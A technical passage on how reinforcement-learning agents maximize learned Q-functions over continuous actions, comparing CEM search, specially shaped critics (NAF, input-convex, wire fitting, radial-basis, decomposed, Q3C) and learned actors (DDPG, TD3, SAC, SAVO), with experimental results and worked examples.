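QT-Opt used CEM both to compute targets and to choose actions. In each of two rounds, CEM drew 64 candidates and kept the best six, so each maximization took 128 critic evaluations. About 1,000 parallel jobs on about 14,000 processor cores computed the targets and stored them for the machines that trained the critic. Training ran at 40 steps per second with batches of 32. If each target was used only once, computing the targets took about 160,000 critic evaluations per second.

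The team considered learned actors too unstable for a system of this size, where repeated tuning runs would have been prohibitively expensive. They also rejected action-convex critics, whose maximum is easy to compute, because grasping values can have several peaks.

Trained only on 580,000 logged grasps, QT-Opt succeeded in 87% of attempts on objects it had never seen. After further training with 28,000 more grasps collected by the current policy, it succeeded in 96%. An earlier system, which predicted only whether the next grasp would succeed, reached 78% after training on 900,000 grasps.

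### Critic errors in QT-Opt

Two of QT-Opt's results suggest that its search found harmful critic errors. One comes from comparing training targets. With ordinary double Q-learning, offline training on the logged grasps gave 63% success on the real robots. With clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of two critic values, it gave 81%. Both runs used CEM, so the gain came from changing the target. In simulation, where 60 virtual robots kept collecting new data, clipping helped only slightly. Kalashnikov and colleagues concluded that clipping mainly helps when training relies on old data. This fits the idea that new data corrects some of the errors that clipping would otherwise have to limit. However, the second value comes from an older copy of the critic, so taking the minimum may slow changes in the targets as well as lower them, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

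Success rose from 87% to 96% after 28,000 fresh grasps were added to the training data. The team suggests that fresh grasps work as "hard negative mining" because they include failures that quickly correct over-optimistic extrapolations. The size of the improvement supports this. Adding 260,000 logged grasps to an initial 320,000 had raised success only as much as the 28,000 fresh ones did, by nine percentage points from 78% to 87%. The comparison isn't exact, because the fresh grasps came with additional training and eventually made up half of each batch. The team also didn't report how much overestimation fell.

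In a simulated test, success depended heavily on the mix of logged actions. Training on 300,000 transitions from a scripted policy gave 20% success, and training on 300,000 from a partly trained QT-Opt policy gave 37%. A half-and-half mix of the two gave 86%, although both policies succeeded in about 30% of their own grasps. The scripted policy tried only a narrow set of actions in each state, so the critic had little data on the other actions that CEM searches over.

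None of these experiments varied CEM's strength by changing the number of candidates or rounds, so QT-Opt's results don't establish whether a stronger maximizer would have done better or worse. QT-Opt reached 96% with a search that was far from exact. The three displacements and the rotation alone give four continuous degrees of freedom, and a grid of 128 points over them would have fewer than four levels for each.

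### Random search against an actor

Shortly before QT-Opt, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Quillen, Jang and colleagues, 2018) compared search with learned actors in simulation. A simulated arm had 15 steps to grasp an object, using four-dimensional actions, and was tested on objects absent from training. The Q-learning agent computed targets using the highest Q-value among 16 uniformly random actions, and chose its own actions using CEM with three rounds of 64 candidates. DDPG instead trained an actor to maximize the critic, and used that actor both to compute targets and to act.

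Q-learning was among the best methods and did especially well with little data, while DDPG generally did poorly. DDPG's success also fell sharply when the researchers changed settings such as the learning rate and network size. They concluded that random search, though crude, is considerably more stable than a second network. Their results only partly support attributing DDPG's problems to its actor, because path consistency learning, which also has an actor, performed poorly but was relatively stable across settings. DDPG also lacked the clipped targets that Fujimoto's group introduced the same year, so a better-designed actor-critic method might have done better.

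Methods that trained the critic on whole-episode returns did slightly better than Q-learning on the harder task of picking one kind of object from clutter, given plenty of data. These methods used no maximization in their targets, though they still used CEM to choose actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that thorough maximization in the targets is necessary.

### Changing what CEM maximizes

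*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Bodnar, Li and colleagues, 2019) kept two rounds of 64 candidates but changed how they are scored. Its critic predicts a distribution of returns, represented by quantiles, instead of only the average. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. A scoring function combines the quantiles into one number, which CEM maximizes. Averaging them gives the usual Q-value, while a risk-averse score gives more weight to bad outcomes.

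They trained every version offline on about 560,000 logged episodes and tested each on 210 real grasps.

| What CEM maximizes | Success on real robots |
|---|---|
| QT-Opt's single value | 70.0% |
| Average of the predicted distribution | 82.0% |
| Risk-seeking score | 78.1% |
| Best risk-averse score | 87.6% |

The gap between 82.0% and 87.6% is only 12 grasps and could be chance. But all three risk-averse scores in the real-world test beat the average, and the best risk-averse score in simulation, which used a different formula, raised success from 92.8% to 95.0% over five runs. However, results for the most risk-averse policy in simulation were unstable during training because it sometimes learned to stop immediately, which carried no penalty.

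This kind of risk aversion differs from pessimism about the critic. The quantiles describe how much outcomes vary because of the environment and the policies that collected the data. They don't measure uncertainty in the critic's weights, so the critic can overestimate an untried action's low quantiles as easily as its average. In simulated offline training, neither QT-Opt nor its distributional versions learned to grasp reliably from data collected by a nearly optimal policy that succeeded 89% of the time. They did better with data from a scripted policy that succeeded 46% of the time. Bodnar and colleagues suspected that the critics' estimates were wrong for actions missing from the data.

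### Later robotic systems

Work on real robots supports the view that CEM needs failures in the training data. *AW-Opt* (Lu, Hausman and colleagues, 2021) trained QT-Opt offline on successful grasps only, and it succeeded in none of 612 test grasps. With failures added, it reached 61%. If every logged episode ends in success, a critic can fit the data by assigning high values to all actions, and maximizing it is then of little help in finding a good one. AWAC, which trains an actor to imitate the actions in the data that its critic scores highly, reached 44% from successes alone because it didn't have to choose among untried actions. It fell to 0% when failures were added.

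In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) also used CEM to compute the targets, and trained one critic offline for 12 real-robot tasks. The resulting policy lifted arbitrary objects in 89% of attempts. For lifting a toy sausage, they compared it with a policy trained on that task alone, which had the same successful episodes but far fewer failures to learn from. The single-task policy succeeded in 3% of attempts and the shared one in 39%. Learning several tasks together may explain part of the gain, but the team also credits the extra failures, many of which were successful grasps of the wrong object.

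In another experiment, Lu and colleagues changed the maximizer used to compute targets during online learning. On a simulated waste-picking task, CEM targets led to more than three times the success of targets that averaged the critic's values over an actor's actions. The actor, which controlled the robot in about a fifth of the episodes, also did better with CEM targets. This is evidence that stronger maximization in targets can help when new data keep arriving. But the actor learned by imitating successful actions, so the result doesn't show that CEM beats an actor trained to maximize the critic's values.

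CEM also worked with larger action spaces. In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) used it to compute targets and to control robots that sorted office waste. The actions had ten dimensions, covering the arm and the mobile base. Their best system, trained on 9,527 hours of robot experience plus simulated data, sorted 84% of misplaced objects in difficult test scenes. They warn that CEM is effective only if the agent's actions fall within the distribution that CEM samples when computing targets. For offline robot learning, *Q-Transformer* (2023) replaced CEM with a method that divides each action dimension into discrete levels and maximizes over one dimension at a time. It also added a training term that keeps the critic's values conservative.

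More recently, *LeWorldModel* uses CEM with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 evaluations per plan, but scores predicted outcomes instead of Q-values. *Follow the Winners* adapts CEM to fine-tuning without a critic. *HOFLON* (2025), a method for industrial process control, maximizes a learned Q-function over actions at each decision. It argues that an actor trained offline can exploit regions where the critic wrongly predicts high values. Removing the actor avoids the instability of training two networks together, but searching the same critic can still find those overrated actions unless the search is constrained to stay near the data.

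## Can the critic be built so that its maximum is known?

A critic can be built so that a formula or a short list of candidates gives its best action, which makes CEM and gradient ascent unnecessary. This restricts how the value depends on the action, but its dependence on the state can still be as complicated as a deep network allows.

### A quadratic critic

Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, introduced normalized advantage functions (NAF), a critic that is quadratic in the action:

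$$Q(s,a)=V(s)-\tfrac12\,(a-\mu(s))^{\top}P(s)\,(a-\mu(s))$$

A network takes the state and outputs a number $V(s)$, an action $\mu(s)$ and a lower-triangular matrix $L(s)$. The diagonal entries of $L$ pass through an exponential, which keeps them positive, and the matrix $P$ is $LL^{\top}$.

Let $\delta=a-\mu(s)$. The subtracted term equals $\tfrac12\lVert L^{\top}\delta\rVert^2$, so it is never negative. Because the diagonal of $L$ is positive, the term is zero only when $\delta=0$. The critic therefore reaches its maximum value, $V(s)$, at $a=\mu(s)$. The training target is $r+\gamma V(s')$, which takes one forward pass to compute.

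Take a robot with two joints, $V=10$, $\mu=(0.3,-0.2)$ and

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=LL^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The subtracted term is $\tfrac12\left[(2\delta_1+\delta_2)^2+\delta_2^2\right]$. Changing only the first torque by 0.5 lowers the value to 9.5, and changing only the second by the same amount lowers it to 9.75. Raising both by 0.5 gives 8.75. Raising the first by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5 gives 9.75, because the second change partly compensates for the first.

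If the actions have limits, the formula gives the best action only when $\mu(s)$ lies within them. For example, with the same $P$, a limit of 1 on each torque, and $\mu=(1.5,0)$, reducing the first torque to 1 gives the action $(1,0)$, which has value 9.5. The action $(1,0.5)$ is also within the limits and has a higher value, 9.75.

Gu and colleagues compared NAF with DDPG on ten simulated tasks, using networks of the same size and reporting each method's best result across several settings. NAF scored higher on six tasks, and on eight it needed fewer episodes to come within 5% of its own best score. On peg insertion, it scored −0.44 against −0.95 for DDPG and needed 130 episodes instead of 690. In a reaching task, the arm trained with DDPG kept fluctuating around the target, while the arm trained with NAF slowed down and stopped there. DDPG scored higher on a two-legged walker, 2.96 against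 1.85. They suggest that manipulation suffers less from the restriction to one peak, and that in walking tasks the quadratic makes it hard to explore alternatives once the method has settled on a good action. They didn't test this explanation separately.

A quadratic can't represent two peaks, a flat top, or a peak that is steeper on one side. Suppose a gripper can reach towards one of two objects, at $a=-0.5$ and $a=0.5$, each worth 1, or between them at $a=0$, which is worth 0. Since the critic can't curve upwards, its best least-squares fit to equal amounts of data on the three actions is an almost flat line at 2/3. The peak $\mu$ can then lie anywhere, including between the objects, where the critic is too high by 2/3. If most of the data come from attempts near one object, the fitted peak moves to that object and the grasp succeeds.

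### Concave critics

Amos, Xu and Kolter kept the single peak but allowed it to have other shapes. In *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016), the network computes $-Q(s,a)$ as a convex function of the action, so $Q$ is concave: between any two actions, its graph never dips below the straight line joining their values. A simple version builds the network from layers of the form

$$z_{k+1}=g\left(W_k z_k+D_k a+b_k(s)\right),\qquad W_k\ge 0,$$

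where the last layer's output is $-Q$ and $g$ is a convex function that never decreases, such as a ReLU. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function. Adding a linear function of the action or applying $g$ keeps it convex. The term $b_k(s)$ can depend on the state in any way. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) gives a similar condition for a variant in which the weights $D_k$ must also be non-negative.

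For example, such a network can represent

$$Q(a)=1-\max(0,a-0.2)-3\max(0,-a),$$

which has a flat top between 0 and 0.2 and falls three times as steeply on the left as on the right.

Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global one, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower one. It still takes repeated steps, and *Input Convex Neural Networks* reports that finding the action takes substantially more computation than with a quadratic. On a simulated four-legged ant, the method scored 1,056, against 1,000 for DDPG and 999 for NAF. The paper attributes its better results to the more flexible shape, but the gap on this task is small.

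A concave critic cannot have two separate peaks. Its value for reaching between the two objects must be at least the average of its values for the two grasps, so the best fit in the grasping example is again flat at 2/3.

### Control points and centroids

Baird and Klopf (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning with High-Dimensional, Continuous Actions*, had already proposed a critic that can have several peaks. Their method, wire fitting, uses a network that outputs $N$ control points for each state, each consisting of an action $a_i(s)$ and a value $y_i(s)$. The critic is a weighted average of the values:

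$$Q(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i(s)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\lVert a-a_i(s)\rVert^2+c_i\,(y_{\max}(s)-y_i(s))}$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the highest of the $N$ values and $c_i\ge 0$ controls the smoothing. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so $Q$ never rises above $y_{\max}$. At the highest control point, both terms in the denominator of its weight vanish, the weight becomes infinite, and $Q$ equals $y_{\max}$. The program can therefore find the best action by picking the control point with the highest of the $N$ values, without computing the interpolation.

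Three control points can represent the grasping example: the two grasps, with values 1 and 0.8, and a point between them with value 0. With every $c_i$ set to 0.1, the critic gives exactly 1 at the better grasp, 0.76 at the other and 0.39 at the point between them. With $c_i=0.01$, the last two figures become 0.79 and 0.07. Smoothing changes the critic's values at the lower points but not its maximum.

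Wire fitting can approximate any continuous function if it has enough control points. With $N$ points, it can represent at most $N$ separate peaks of equal maximum height, and it can't reproduce a sudden jump exactly. Baird and Klopf combined wire fitting with Q-learning to control an inverted pendulum.

Radial-basis critics are also weighted averages, but their weights fall exponentially with distance. Asadi, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Radial-Basis Value Functions for Continuous Control*, used

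$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\beta\lVert a-a_i(s)\rVert}\,v_i(s)}{\sum_i e^{-\beta\lVert a-a_i(s)\rVert}},$$

where the network learns the locations $a_i$, called centroids, and their values $v_i$. The agent computes $Q_\beta$ at each centroid and picks the best.

With one action dimension, choosing the best centroid gives the exact maximum. As the action moves between two neighbouring centroids, the weights of all centroids on its left keep the same ratios to each other, and so do the weights of those on its right. The critic is therefore a mixture of two fixed averages, one for each side, and cannot switch between rising and falling until the action reaches the next centroid. Beyond the outermost centroids, the critic is constant.

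In several dimensions, the maximum can lie away from every centroid. For example, suppose three centroids of value 1 are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, and three of value 0 are twice as far out in the same directions. With $\beta=1$, the critic's value is 0.731 at the centre and 0.726 at the best centroid. Asadi and colleagues proved that the gap between the maximum and the best centroid's value shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows. In this example, it is about one millionth with $\beta=5$. The bound in their proof depends on $\beta$ times the distance between centroids, so it is weak when centroids are close together.

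A larger $\beta$ also makes the critic more local, so each action takes its value from the nearest centroid. The critic's slope can't exceed $\beta/2$ times the difference between the highest and lowest centroid values, so a small $\beta$ rules out narrow peaks, whether real or erroneous. In experiments, intermediate values of $\beta$ often worked best.

Asadi and colleagues trained their agent, RBF-DQN, on six simulated tasks with 20 runs each. It clearly outperformed NAF and the input-convex critic, and matched or beat DDPG, TD3 and SAC, a widely used method with a randomized actor. They also gave DDPG a radial-basis critic and replaced the actor's action in the target with the best centroid. This improved DDPG. Better maximization in the target may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of changing the critic's shape.

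### One dimension at a time

Another way to make maximization easy is to give each action dimension its own value and add them up. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, allowed a few levels per dimension and used the critic

$$Q(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}Q_j(s,a_j),$$

where $M$ is the number of dimensions. Changing one dimension doesn't affect the other terms, so choosing the best level for each dimension separately gives the best action on the grid. With 38 dimensions and three levels, the network needs 114 outputs to cover about $1.4\times10^{18}$ actions. The maximum is exact only on this grid, and an action between two levels might be better.

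The sum can't represent interactions between dimensions in the same state. For any such critic,

$$Q(1,1)+Q(-1,-1)=Q(1,-1)+Q(-1,1).$$

Suppose two motors can each push forward or backward, and an action is worth 1 if they push in the same direction and −1 if they don't. If a critic adds a separate value for each motor, its best fit to equal amounts of data on the four actions is zero for all of them, so the maximizer can't tell good actions from bad ones. Methods that choose the dimensions in sequence, such as Q-Transformer, avoid this because each choice can depend on the earlier ones.

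Seyde and colleagues tested their agent, DecQN, on a similar game, which it couldn't solve consistently when the penalty for opposite actions was high. It did solve a longer version in which the actions accelerated a moving point. The point's velocity was part of the state, so each action dimension could use it to match the other's direction. In another small game, the critic learned the wrong values from uniformly random actions, but training found the best policy when half of the actions were chosen using the critic's own estimates. The critic was then accurate near the best policy, and its errors elsewhere didn't prevent training from finding that policy.

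On simulated robots with up to 38 action dimensions, DecQN performed about as well as the strong actor-critic methods D4PG and DMPO, even though each dimension had only three levels (full force in either direction, or none). On tasks with few dimensions, it also performed about as well as an ordinary critic with one output per grid action, so leaving out the interactions seems to have hardly reduced performance there. With more dimensions, the ordinary critic ran out of memory.

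Coarse actions are less of a problem when the reward doesn't penalize large forces. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Growing Q-Networks* that robots usually need smoother control to save energy and reduce wear, but that penalizing force from the start can hinder exploration. Their agent starts with a coarse grid and refines it during training.

### Q3C

Earlier attempts to combine wire fitting with deep networks gave poor or unstable results. Korkmaz and colleagues revived the method in 2025 with Q3C (Q-learning for continuous control with control-points). One network outputs the $N$ actions for a state, a second scores each action, and the wire-fitting formula interpolates between them. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so the same networks define both the critic and the policy.

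Q3C adds four changes to plain wire fitting:

- A shared network scores each control point from its action. In the original design the value was a separate output, so two nearly identical actions could have very different values.
- The interpolation uses only the $k$ points with the largest weights, typically 10 out of 20, so that distant points don't affect the result.
- An extra training loss, the average of $1/(\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert+\varepsilon)$ over pairs of points, pushes the points apart. Without it, they tend to gather at the edges of the action range.
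- The weights use value differences rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the smoothing decreases during training. Large rewards therefore don't drown out the distances between actions.

Q3C uses four techniques from TD3: target networks, exploration noise, slightly randomized target actions and the minimum of two critics. The target is therefore lower than the maximum of one critic, even though the agent can compute that maximum exactly.

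Korkmaz and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds. In the restricted tasks, marked "Box" in the table, only actions inside certain spheres have an effect. Neighbouring actions can therefore have very different values, and the Q-function has jumps and many local peaks.

| Task | TD3 | NAF | Plain wire fitting | RBF-DQN | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 | 501 | 1,988 | 2,189 | 3,206 |
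| BipedalWalker | 310 | −108 | 70 | 265 | 290 |
| Walker2d | 4,771 | 2,180 | 2,462 | 782 | 3,977 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 | 3,532 | 7,546 | 6,176 | 9,469 |
| Ant | 5,168 | −18 | 1,155 | 1,674 | 3,698 |
| InvertedPendulumBox | 783 | 910 | 386 | 862 | 1,000 |
| HopperBox | 1,407 | 462 | 170 | 1,641 | 1,974 |
| HalfCheetahBox | 2,277 | 4,867 | −2,140 | 2,238 | 4,358 |

On the ordinary tasks, Q3C came close to TD3 except on Ant and, less clearly, Walker2d. It did far better than the other actor-free methods on most of these tasks. RBF-DQN had matched TD3 in its own paper, but in this comparison it fell well behind on every task except Pendulum, a simple task that the table omits. The two papers differed in training budget and implementation, so it is unclear why their results disagree. In a preliminary test on a simulated hand with 26 action dimensions, Q3C with 70 control points matched TD3.

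Q3C had a higher average score than TD3 on all three restricted tasks, and it reached the maximum score on InvertedPendulumBox in every run. On HopperBox, scores varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be chance. Korkmaz and colleagues plausibly attribute TD3's lower scores to its actor climbing to local peaks, but they didn't measure how far the actor's actions fell short of a frozen critic's maximum. NAF had the highest average on HalfCheetahBox, so a critic with a single smooth peak can be enough even when the true Q-function has jumps.

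The exact maximum didn't make training faster overall. Q3C took 58 minutes to reach a good score on Hopper, compared with 33 for TD3, because the interpolation used up the time saved by removing the actor. On HalfCheetahBox, Q3C took four hours, while PPO, which trains an actor without maximizing a Q-function, took one.

Removing the loss that spreads out the control points lowered the score from 3,206 to 1,921 on Hopper and from 9,469 to 5,283 on HalfCheetah. Removing any of the other three changes lowered these scores less. Every version could find its own critic's maximum exactly, so the differences must come from how well the critic learned and what data the agent collected. Strong maximization is therefore not enough for good performance.

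### Misfit instead of spikes

The comparisons of NAF, RBF-DQN and Q3C with actor-critic methods report returns, but not how far the critic's values exceeded those returns. Claims about how these designs affect overestimation therefore rest on argument rather than measurement.

The argument for these critics is that they can't fit every error in their training targets. Suppose 100 values of a single torque are equally good, and their targets have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The maximum of a critic that fits every target is too high by $2.51\,\sigma$ on average. A quadratic has only three coefficients, so ordinary least squares leaves a typical error of about $\sigma\sqrt{3/100}=0.17\,\sigma$, and this error is similar at neighbouring actions. More data would reduce it further, but neither more data nor exact maximization can correct misfit, as in the grasping example,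 where the critic stays too high by 2/3 between the objects.

More flexible designs leave more room for error. Q3C's maximum is the highest of $N$ scores from an unrestricted network, so the calculations for the best of $n$ candidates apply to its control points. With 20 equally good points and independent errors, the highest score would be too high by $1.87\,\sigma$. An actor-critic method with 20 candidates would have the same bias, but a stronger search could find higher errors between the candidates, whereas Q3C's interpolation rules out any value above the highest control-point score.

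A decomposed critic has few outputs, but maximizing it can combine the most favourable error from every dimension. In the example with 38 dimensions, if the errors of all 114 outputs are independent, the estimated value of the best action is too high by about 5.2 times the standard deviation of a typical action's error. For a table with an independent error for each of the $1.4\times10^{18}$ actions, the figure would be about 8.9. Decomposition reduces the bias in this model, but by much less than the small number of outputs suggests.

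A simple shape can also extrapolate badly. In the earlier example, where the robot has tried torques only up to half the limit, a quadratic or concave critic can fit the data with a line that keeps rising. Its exact maximum is then at full torque, which makes the robot fall. With control points, the result depends on the values the network gives to points outside the data, and training hardly constrains those values. Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that Q3C's interpolation might limit overestimation in offline learning, but they didn't test this. The loss that spreads the points out could reduce any such benefit, because it pushes some of them into regions where a fixed dataset has no actions.

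## How does a learned actor maximize a critic, and is it really weaker?

An actor doesn't need a critic with a special shape, only one whose slope it can follow. The simplest kind is deterministic: a network $\pi_\phi$ with weights $\phi$ that outputs a single action for each state. Training raises the average value that the critic gives to these actions,

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\left[Q_\theta(s,\pi_\phi(s))\right],$$

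where $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer.

### The deterministic actor update

Changing a weight changes the action, which in turn changes the critic's value. The chain rule multiplies these two effects:

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\left[\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\,\nabla_\phi\pi_\phi(s)\right]$$

Suppose in some state the critic's value rises by 2 per unit of torque, and the torque rises by 0.4 per unit of one of the actor's weights. The value then rises by 0.8 per unit of that weight. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.001 increases the weight by 0.0008, the torque by 0.00032 and the critic's value by 0.00064. The critic's weights stay fixed during this step. No reward appears in the formula, so the actor learns about the environment only through the critic.

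After each time step, DDPG draws a batch from the replay buffer, takes one gradient step on the critic and then one on the actor, and moves the target copies of both slightly towards the current weights. TD3 updates its actor the same way, using the first of its two critics, but only once for every two critic updates.

Lillicrap et al. cite a 2014 proof by Silver et al. that this formula gives the gradient of the policy's real performance. But the proof is for the true Q-function, while DDPG uses a learned critic and old data. *ACE* (2018), which trains several actors for one critic, notes that nobody had proved that DDPG's updates improve the policy. It suggests that DDPG may succeed because of the gradient ascent itself. On that view, the actor update is best understood as approximately maximizing the critic.

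### One optimization problem per state

In Amos's terms, each state defines one problem, finding the action that maximizes $Q_\theta(s,\cdot)$, and the actor predicts the solution. He calls such a model fully amortized because, once trained, it outputs an action without evaluating the critic. DDPG and TD3 train the actor without solved examples to copy from an expert or a search procedure. They need only the critic's gradient with respect to the action, evaluated at the actor's own output.

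For a simulated humanoid with 17 action dimensions, Amos compared a trained policy with running Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer, from scratch for each state. The policy chose actions for 1,000 states in 0.65 milliseconds, about 1,000 times faster than Adam. He measured the quality of the actions by the critic's values, not by real returns.

The actor uses the same weights in every state, so it often can't output the best action in all of them. For example, an actor with a single weight, $\pi_w(s)=ws$, might face two equally common states, $s=1$ and $s=2$. In both, the critic's value is $-(a-1)^2$, so the best action is 1, but no weight gives that action in both states. The average value is highest at $w=0.6$, where the actions are 0.6 and 1.2 and the amortization gap averages 0.10. A real actor has many more weights and can come much closer, but it also has to handle many more states.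 Iterative actors can shrink the gap by refining their first action with further steps on the critic.

### SAC's entropy bonus

SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add a bonus for randomness to the reward:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right]$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ is the average of $-\log\pi(a|s)$, which is high when the distribution is spread out. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much the randomness is worth. In each state, the actor therefore minimizes

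$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|s)}\left[\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s)-Q_\theta(s,a)\right].$$

If the distribution could have any shape, the solution would be proportional to $\exp(Q_\theta(s,a)/\alpha)$. Actions with higher values would be more likely, but no action would be ruled out. In practice, the actor usually outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between that Gaussian and the ideal distribution. Amos shows that if the distribution shrinks to a single action, the problem becomes ordinary maximization of the critic, as in DDPG.

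For a quadratic critic, the cost of the bonus is easy to calculate. Near a peak at $\mu$, let the critic's value be $V-\tfrac h2(a-\mu)^2$. The ideal distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the peak with variance $\alpha/h$, and a random draw from it falls short of the maximum by

$$\frac h2\cdot\frac{\alpha}{h}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

on average. The shortfall doesn't depend on how sharp the peak is, because the actor spreads out less around a sharper one. With $d$ action dimensions it is $\alpha d/2$. An agent that takes the mean of the Gaussian at deployment avoids this loss.

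The bonus also affects which peak the actor prefers. The earlier CEM example had a broad peak of height 0.8 and a peak of height 1 that was ten times narrower. The ideal distribution puts about 85% of its probability on the narrow peak at $\alpha=0.05$, but only about 22% at $\alpha=0.2$. A single Gaussian does best around the peak with more probability, so at $\alpha=0.2$ it should settle on the broad peak even though it is lower. This protects the agent if the narrow peak is an error in the critic, but lowers its return if the peak is real.

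### What holds the actor back

Several features can make an actor a weaker maximizer than a thorough search:

- It makes one forward pass per state and doesn't check the answer against the critic.
- All states share its limited capacity, so a better action in one state can mean a worse one in another.
- The critic keeps changing, and the actor's weights still partly reflect older versions.
- Each update follows the slope at the current action, so a higher peak on the far side of a valley has no effect.
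- It outputs one action or a distribution with one peak. If the best action jumps from left to right as the state changes, a continuous network has to pass through the poor actions in between.
- In SAC, the entropy bonus rewards it for keeping some probability on lower-valued actions.

Some of these are side effects of saving computation. Lillicrap and colleagues chose an actor, which needs only a single forward pass, because they considered a new search at every step too slow. Using one network in this way means its capacity is shared, and training it with local steps also saves computation. Haarnoja's group restrict the actor to distributions that are easy to compute with, such as Gaussians. This gives up part of a benefit they attribute to the entropy bonus, that a policy can keep several equally good kinds of action.

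Other restraints are deliberate. Haarnoja and colleagues say they maximize entropy for exploration and stability. DDPG computes its targets with slowly changing copies of both the actor and the critic. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG needed both copies to train consistently without diverging, and they accepted that this might slow learning. Fujimoto and colleagues delay TD3's actor updates so that the critic's error can shrink before the actor learns from it, but they warn that an actor with too few updates wouldn't learn properly.

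TD3 also adds noise to the action in the training target, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped to ±0.5. Fujimoto's group worried that a deterministic actor can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic, and averaging over nearby actions flattens such peaks in the targets. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on TD3 and still gives this reason for the noise. The noise smooths the critic but does not constrain the actor, which is still trained to move toward any peaks that remain.

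### SAVO: actors that get stuck

*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) tests whether actors miss better actions in practice. It restricts simulated control tasks as in the Q3C tests, so that only actions inside certain spheres work normally. Good actions can then lie far apart, with poor ones between them. An invalid action gives the hopping and walking robots zero torque. In the two pendulum tasks, zero force is often the best action, so an agent could succeed by choosing invalid actions if they applied no force. Invalid actions therefore push the cart to the left in those tasks.

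In the restricted pendulum task, the action is a single force, so the critic's value can be plotted for every possible action. In one state, TD3's fully trained actor had settled on a lower peak of the critic even though there was a higher one elsewhere. In the ordinary pendulum task, a single actor was enough.

Their method, SAVO (successive actors for value optimization), typically uses three actors and takes whichever proposed action the critic scores highest. If all the actors climbed the same critic, they could end up on the same peak. Each later actor therefore climbs a surrogate critic, which raises every value below the best one found so far to that level:

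$$\Psi_i(s,a)=\max\left(Q_\theta(s,a),\;\max_{j<i}Q_\theta(s,a_j)\right)$$

In the example with two peaks, suppose the first actor is at the top of the broad peak, where the value is 0.8. The surrogate is then flat at 0.8 everywhere except between actions 0.68 and 0.72, where the narrow peak rises above it. This removes the broad peak but leaves an actor on the flat part with no slope to follow. SAVO therefore trains a network to approximate each surrogate, and the smoother approximation can slope towards the narrow peak.

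Choosing the action the critic scores highest from several actors' proposals is a stronger form of maximization. On a frozen critic, the chosen action can't score lower than the first actor's. Jain's group prove that the resulting policy is also at least as good in actual return, but the proof requires the exact Q-function of the current policy. With a learned critic, the extra actors could instead find actions that score higher only because the critic overestimates them.

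Stronger maximization improved returns in the SAVO experiments. SAVO outperformed a single TD3 actor overall on seven tasks (four restricted control tasks, a grid world, and two recommender systems), with ten runs each. It also outperformed three ordinary actors, random sampling around one actor, and CEM. In one comparison on simulated control, adding actors raised the average return from 1,108 to 2,927 and then 3,517, while the time needed to choose an action rose from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds. SAVO and TD3 performed about equally on the ordinary versions of the control tasks, so more actors help mainly when the critic has several peaks.

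These comparisons involve different critics, since each agent also used its own maximizer in its training targets. Jain and colleagues came closer to isolating the maximizer by taking a fully trained SAVO agent, removing the additional actors and letting the first one act alone. The agent's return fell considerably. The critic was the same, so the additional actors must have been finding actions that were really better. The test favours SAVO somewhat, because this critic had learned from data that all three actors helped to collect.

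Periodically resetting TD3's networks, a known remedy for biases formed early in training, didn't help in the grid world. SAC did better than TD3 on some restricted tasks and worse on others, so a randomized actor doesn't reliably avoid the problem. In a preliminary test on the restricted double pendulum, where SAC did worse than TD3, adding actors to SAC significantly improved its performance.

SAVO also did better without TD3's target noise, which averages the critic's values over neighbouring actions. When those values differ widely, averaging hides good actions as well as false peaks. SAVO still used TD3's minimum over two critics in the targets, however. Its results are therefore evidence that a stronger maximizer helps when pessimism limits its errors, but they don't show what would happen without that pessimism.

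### Does a weaker maximizer overestimate less?

If actors often miss the critic's highest value, one might expect them to avoid overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues argued in 2018 that even one small actor step can cause it. From the same starting policy $\pi$, they compare two updates of equal length. One follows the critic's gradient and leads to $\pi_c$. The other follows the gradient of the true Q-function, which the agent doesn't know, and leads to $\pi_t$. For small enough steps,

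$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_c(s))]\ge\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_t(s))]\ge\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_t(s))]\ge\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_c(s))].$$

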